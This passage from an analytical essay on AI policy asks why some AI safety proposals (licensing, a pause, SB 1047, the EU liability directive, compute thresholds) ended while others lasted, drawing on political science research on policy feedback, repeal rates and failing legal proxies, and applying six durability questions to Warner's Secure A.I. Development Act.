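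Elections explain less in the other cases. The same governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The EU kept its threshold after the 2024 European elections and the arrival of a new Commission, but soon dropped the liability directive. Licensing came back under a president who had campaigned against AI regulation.

The explanation based on how easily a commitment could be cancelled fits the table better. A single person or institution could drop each of Altman's licensing proposal, Anthropic's promise, Biden's order and the Commission's directive, and all four ended. The compute thresholds written into statutes in California and the EU remain in place.

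This pattern is partly to be expected, because a proposal becomes a statute only if it has enough support to pass. California's law is also barely a year old. Ease of reversal explains how a proposal ended, but not why anyone wanted to end it. Biden kept his own order in place for his last 14 months in office, although he could have revoked it at any time.

Veto points, the stages at which one person or a minority can stop a law, matter for much the same reason. A minority of governments could block the liability directive, and Cruz could stop Warner's bill by objecting. But the same obstacles protect a rule once it has passed, as France and Germany have found in trying to get the EU threshold raised.

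Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017) argue in *The imperfect agenda-setter* that EU proposals are more likely to fail when the Commission is unsure whose vote will be decisive. They studied proposals from 1993 to 2009 on which Parliament and the Council shared the final say. Their explanation could apply to the liability directive if the Commission misjudged in 2022 how many governments would resist it.

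### How often proposals fail anyway

Only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, so the failure of a licensing or pause bill needs no explanation specific to AI. In California, Newsom vetoed about 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024. Based on that rate alone, SB 1047 had roughly a one in six chance of being vetoed.

The European Commission withdraws few of its proposals. Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020), in *Responsive Withdrawal?*, followed 1,288 proposals that were on the EU's agenda between 2006 and 2018. They counted each proposal once for every year in which the Commission could have withdrawn it, which gave 3,681 observations. The Commission announced a withdrawal in 151 of these, or 4.1%. In total, it announced the withdrawal of about 12% of the proposals, and it later reversed its decision on eight of them.

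The odds that a proposal's withdrawal would be announced were almost five times as high in a Commission's first or last year, and rose by about 80% with each year the proposal had been waiting. Proposals that got a lot of press coverage were less likely to be withdrawn. The distance between the political positions of the decisive governments and members of Parliament had only a weak effect, so the existence of veto points alone does not predict much.

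The liability directive was more than two years old when the new Commission put it on its first withdrawal list. If a proposal has a 2% chance of withdrawal in an ordinary year, multiplying its odds by five raises the chance to about 9%. That would make the withdrawal much less surprising, but one still wouldn't have predicted it from the timing alone. Reh and colleagues' data also stop in 2018, two Commissions earlier.

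Many proposals get stuck without being formally withdrawn. By the end of March 2022, the Commission had made 288 proposals since the 2019 elections, and 29 of them, about 10%, were blocked or making difficult progress, according to Agence Europe's *More than 200 legislative proposals are expected by May 2024* (2022). In 2025 the new Commission dropped a list of 37 proposals that included the liability directive, according to Lider's *European Commission in the Trash* (2025). An explanation specific to AI would also need to account for the other 36 proposals.

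### The selection problem

Six of the seven proposals were chosen because they lost their support, which makes it easy to mistake anything common in AI policy for a cause of failure. For example, companies lobbied against nearly all of these proposals, but they would probably also have lobbied against similar proposals that succeeded.

The EU's compute threshold survived expert criticism, industry lobbying, a shift towards deregulation and DeepSeek, so none of these pressures is enough on its own to end a compute threshold. California's second attempt also supports this conclusion.

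But one surviving proposal isn't enough to show which of its advantages helped it survive, and it provides little evidence about what happened to ideas as different as electronic personhood or a pause.

The seven cases are also not independent of each other. Trump's election directly affected the federal thresholds and changed the context for the licensing and pause proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in most of the American cases. A fairer test would follow every AI proposal that a legislature, government or major company endorsed in one year, such as 2023. Even that would leave out proposals that opponents stopped before they won any endorsement.

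### Whether the proposals ended quietly

Licensing did end quietly, in that later texts left it out, although Altman's change of mind is on the public record. The pause also faded quietly in 2023, but Anthropic published its weaker promise in 2026.

An open letter about electronic personhood got a lot of publicity, but the proposal was later dropped with little notice. The Commission announced the withdrawal of the liability directive in an annex, but Vance's speech that day and months of argument in Parliament drew attention to it.

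The veto of SB 1047 was national news, and Trump had openly promised to revoke Biden's executive order, so neither was abandoned quietly. Later state laws did quietly drop SB 1047's liability provisions, and the export rule quietly stayed on the books for 18 months after officials had stopped enforcing it.

By September 2026, AI policy was getting a lot of public attention. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the House's recess until it had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Congress still didn't pass any before the election.

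## What makes a safety rule last

Political scientists who study reform have found that a law is most at risk in its first ten years or so, and that it has a good chance of surviving if people and organisations come to depend on it. But AI can change so much in ten years that a safety rule still in force no longer covers the right models. Ideally, a rule would be hard for opponents to cancel and easy for regulators to update. It is hard to have both, because an official who can update a rule can usually weaken it too.

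### Airlines and taxes

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major American reforms after Congress passed them, in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading and government purchasing. Most were meant to benefit the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them. Kelman, who helped lead the purchasing reforms, notes in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that most of the reforms Patashnik studied lost much of their effect. Politicians often "smothered" them, leaving the original law on the books while adding new policies that defeated its purpose.

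Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled routes and fares. Congress opened the industry to competition and abolished the board, which had been the old system's main defender in government. Some of the airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, and new ones invested in routes that made sense only in a competitive market. Soon few of the remaining companies would have gained from a return to regulation.

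The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and closed loopholes, but its reforms did not last. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point out that the act did not change how Congress passes tax bills or protect the new system from lobbyists. Loopholes returned, and even George H. W. Bush, vice president when the act passed, pushed for new ones as president.

Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they break up the arrangements that supported the old policy and create groups with a stake in the new one. We can't tell from a handful of reforms how often this happens. Deregulation also had an advantage over safety rules because it let companies do things they could profit from, while a safety rule usually costs them money.

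### Policies that create their own supporters

Political scientists call this kind of effect policy feedback. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Paul Pierson argued that a policy gives people resources and incentives, which they then defend, and influences how they understand politics. In his book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he examined how welfare programmes fared when Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to cut them. Some proved vulnerable, but most held up well because cuts hurt specific groups, who fought back, and won the government little support from anyone else.

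Social Security, the American public pension, had a weak start. Workers began paying for it in 1937 but were not due to receive pensions until 1942. Congress brought the date forward to 1940, made the pensions more generous and extended them to surviving dependants. In time, pensioners became one of the most active groups in American politics.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 failed to win such support. It offered older people coverage for prescription drugs but made them pay for it, with the richest paying up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. Congress had passed the act overwhelmingly but voted by large margins to repeal it about a year later.

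An AI safety rule could easily end up in the same position. If it works, its main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, so nobody can point to what they gained, while the companies that pay for it know what it costs them. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that policies with widely spread benefits can still last if they change institutions or pay someone to provide a service. Illinois's requirement for annual audits might last because audit firms would earn money from it and so have a reason to defend it, though they would have that reason even if the audits didn't work. The audits don't begin until 2028, so few firms earn anything from the law yet.

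Research on policy feedback also has a selection problem. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a complaint that scholars have mostly studied policies where feedback appeared, which makes it hard to predict when it will.

### How often Congress undoes its laws

Larger datasets give a better idea of how often programmes change or end. Patashnik described a study of federal programmes by Berry, Burden and Howell on a Niskanen Center podcast. He said a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, including a 1% chance of ending outright, and that the risk fell after that. At those rates, about one programme in ten ends within its first decade, and between a third and two-fifths either change or end.

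*Political Learning from Rare Events* found that the relationship between a US federal agency's age and its survival is also complicated. It studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 to test a claim by Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, that older government bureaus are less likely to die. Its explanation for the pattern is that politicians abolish an agency only after they have had time to learn about it, so a new agency is not at its most vulnerable on its first day.

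Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead examined every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely kind to pass either chamber. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa explains that most repeals happen within ten years of a law's passage. They are most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long absence. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If poor performance rarely leads to repeal, good design may do less to protect a rule than its drafters hope.

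Republicans wanted to undo two of President Biden's laws, one subsidising chip factories and the other clean energy. Ragusa thought both had a good chance of surviving because companies in many Republican districts were receiving the money. In July 2025 Congress increased the tax credit for chip factories but ended or cut back many of the clean energy credits. Congress did not fully repeal the clean energy law, so Ragusa's forecast was not exactly wrong, but having beneficiaries didn't protect most of that law.

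The evidence is less clear on whether a law needs support from both parties to last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress is more likely to amend laws passed by diverse coalitions or under divided government. But Patashnik cites a finding by Ragusa and Birkhead that Congress is more likely to repeal a law if only the majority party supported it. Both findings can be true if politicians amend compromises and try to repeal laws that only their opponents supported. A federal AI law passed in 2027 would need a Democratic Congress and, unless Congress overrode a veto, President Trump's consent. One might therefore expect later Congresses to amend it often but not to repeal it.

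### Six questions about an AI rule

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommend that analysts check a policy for warning signs before it passes, instead of asking only whether it has the votes. The research and the AI cases suggest six questions of this kind:

1. Can one official reverse it? Most executive orders are never revoked, but a new president can end an unpopular one in a day.
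2. Does an institution with staff and a budget depend on it? An office that would lose its main job has a strong reason to defend the rule. A busy agency that does the work on the side may hardly notice if it stops.
3. Do regulated firms gain from keeping it? A company that has already paid to comply may want its competitors to do the same, and many companies prefer one predictable rule to several conflicting ones.
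4. Can officials update its trigger without a new law? The European Commission has this power over its compute threshold.
5. Does it rest on one measure of risk? If so, a single technical advance can make the whole rule miss its target.
6. Is a prepared text ready when attention returns? This matters more for reviving a rule than for keeping one, because policy windows close quickly.

A rule can do well on the first three questions and still become useless. That happened to several technology laws.

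### When a legal proxy stops working

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for driving safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but the limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to be careful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, defines governance misspecification as what happens when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The rule may be overinclusive, covering things it has no reason to cover, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. A fixed compute threshold can become both at once, as its critics predict.

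Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was overinclusive. It defined them so broadly that it also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties to the music industry, was underinclusive. Congress expected everyone to use digital tape, and its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an early MP3 player was exempt because it copied music from a computer, so the act, though still in force, no longer applied to the way people copied music.

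The closest parallel to compute thresholds is the US control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign companies soon sold machines that fast, so the Clinton administration raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. But by the late 1990s people could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which no limit on the speed of a single machine could prevent. The government kept the measure until 2006, nearly seven years after it had stopped making sense.

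The administration updated its rule quite often, but it changed the number instead of changing what the rule measured, as it needed to. Regulators could repeat this mistake by raising a training-compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP when much of a model's ability comes from computation used after training.

A legislature can also let a rule weaken by leaving it alone, which political scientists call drift. *Litigating Policy Drift* gives the example of a minimum wage set in dollars, which falls in real terms unless someone raises it. People who benefit from drift have a reason to block updates, and they can deny having chosen the result.

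### The cost of keeping a rule up to date

The Institute for Law and AI suggests avoiding proxies where possible. When a rule needs a proxy, it mainly suggests purpose clauses, periodic reviews and faster updates.

A purpose clause states what a law is for, so that courts can use it to interpret unclear terms. If a law said that its compute threshold was meant to identify models capable of mass harm, a judge could use that purpose to decide how to count an unfamiliar kind of training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. Purpose clauses also make the law less predictable, which is a problem for a company that is about to spend $1 billion on training and wants a number it can check beforehand. Start-ups made a similar complaint about the first version of SB 1047.

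Periodic review would catch some failing proxies, but agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A review also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for, possibly when nobody else is paying attention.

An agency with delegated power to update a rule can act quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia designed two new chips that complied with the limits. A year later the department banned their export too, with a rule that took effect within a week of its announcement. But American agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider comments first, and skipping those steps can lead to lawsuits.

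The greater danger is that officials will use the same power to weaken the rule. Computer makers were losing sales to foreign competitors when the Clinton administration raised its limits, so each increase could have been a sensible correction, a concession to industry or both. The same is true of France and Germany's campaign to raise the EU's threshold. To make quiet weakening harder, a legislature could let regulators tighten a rule quickly but require them to publish their reasons and wait longer before loosening it. But if the threshold comes to cover many ordinary models and regulators can't easily raise it, companies will have a good case for repeal.

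Combining compute with tests, as Heim and Koessler recommended, is probably a better safeguard, but tests are proxies too. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics get worse when people optimise for them, and that regulators who replace each failed test with a better one will always be trying to catch up. It calls for oversight systems that can detect when their own measures are failing.

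### Objections to aiming for durability

The supercomputer controls support the case against making AI rules last. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that law itself can threaten the future and rejecting the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. A rule written in a hurry after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in may reflect a poor understanding of what went wrong, and if the rule gains supporters, they will defend that mistake along with the rest of it.

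Another objection is democratic. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can entrench their preferences without changing any voting rules, by adopting policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. A safety law designed so that auditors and the biggest AI companies profit from it would be an example, and later voters might find it very hard to undo.

An expiry date would deal with both objections by forcing legislators to vote again, but it suits safety rules badly. Patashnik advises setting early expiry dates only for programmes that will quickly win strong supporters, such as dental benefits for pensioners, and trying to make others last at least ten years. A safety rule belongs in the second group. Legislators could compromise by making the duty to test permanent and giving only the threshold an expiry date, so that regulators have to justify the threshold again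 every few years.

A lack of rules can also become entrenched. Companies that build data centres and products expecting to release models freely will resist later limits, for the same reason that the new airlines would have resisted a return to regulation. Waiting until the technology is better understood can therefore make limits harder to introduce.

The strongest argument for voluntary accords is speed. Six AI companies accepted outside audits under the White House accord on the day the Senate's talks were reported to have stalled. The accord fails most of the six questions, but if dangerous models are only months away, a weak promise now could do more good than a strong law in 2028. A promise can also lead to a rule. Leading companies agreed to test their models, and three months later Biden's order required them to report the results.

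But an accord can also reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Patashnik and Zelizer note that legislators often pass symbolic laws, which let them support a popular cause without facing the burdens of real change. A president and chief executives can do the same with an accord. The accord would be more than symbolic if it produced something a later law could use, such as trained auditors and published test methods.

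### The questions applied to Warner's bill

Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The bill is a convenient example because it has a full text.

| Question | Answer for Warner's bill |
|---|---|
| Can one official reverse it? | Not once it is law, though officials could fail to enforce it |
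| Does an institution depend on it? | Only slightly; the NSA has staff and money but many other jobs |
| Do regulated firms gain from keeping it? | Possibly, if it replaced case-by-case negotiation |
| Can officials update its trigger? | Largely; it covers models that are good at dangerous tasks and sets no compute threshold |
| Does it rest on one measure? | It covers several kinds of danger but relies on judging what a model can do |
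| Is a text ready? | Yes, though Warner must reintroduce it after 3 January |

The bill's biggest weakness is that few people would have a stake in keeping it. The NSA would survive without it, and handing over weights would not by itself protect a company from export controls like those the government used against Anthropic in June. Congress could give the NSA and companies more reason to keep it by funding a dedicated testing unit and promising companies a decision by the end of the 21 days. With that deadline, however, an understaffed unit might let a dangerous model through when its time ran out.

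The flexible trigger should stay useful longer than a compute threshold, but, as with other capability thresholds, nobody can apply it until the model exists. Adding a compute threshold for early notice would help, as long as crossing it required only a report.

These answers can't predict whether Congress will pass the bill, whether Trump would sign it, or whether 21 days is long enough to find anything dangerous. They also don't show how much each question matters, so a rule with a devoted agency and hostile companies might or might not outlast one with an indifferent agency and supportive companies. The statistics come largely from federal programmes and laws that had little to do with fast-changing technology, and the AI cases helped suggest the questions, so they can't also confirm them. A fairer test would be to answer the questions now for the laws in California, New York and Illinois,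 then check which laws remain in 2036, when all three will be at least ten years old if they survive.
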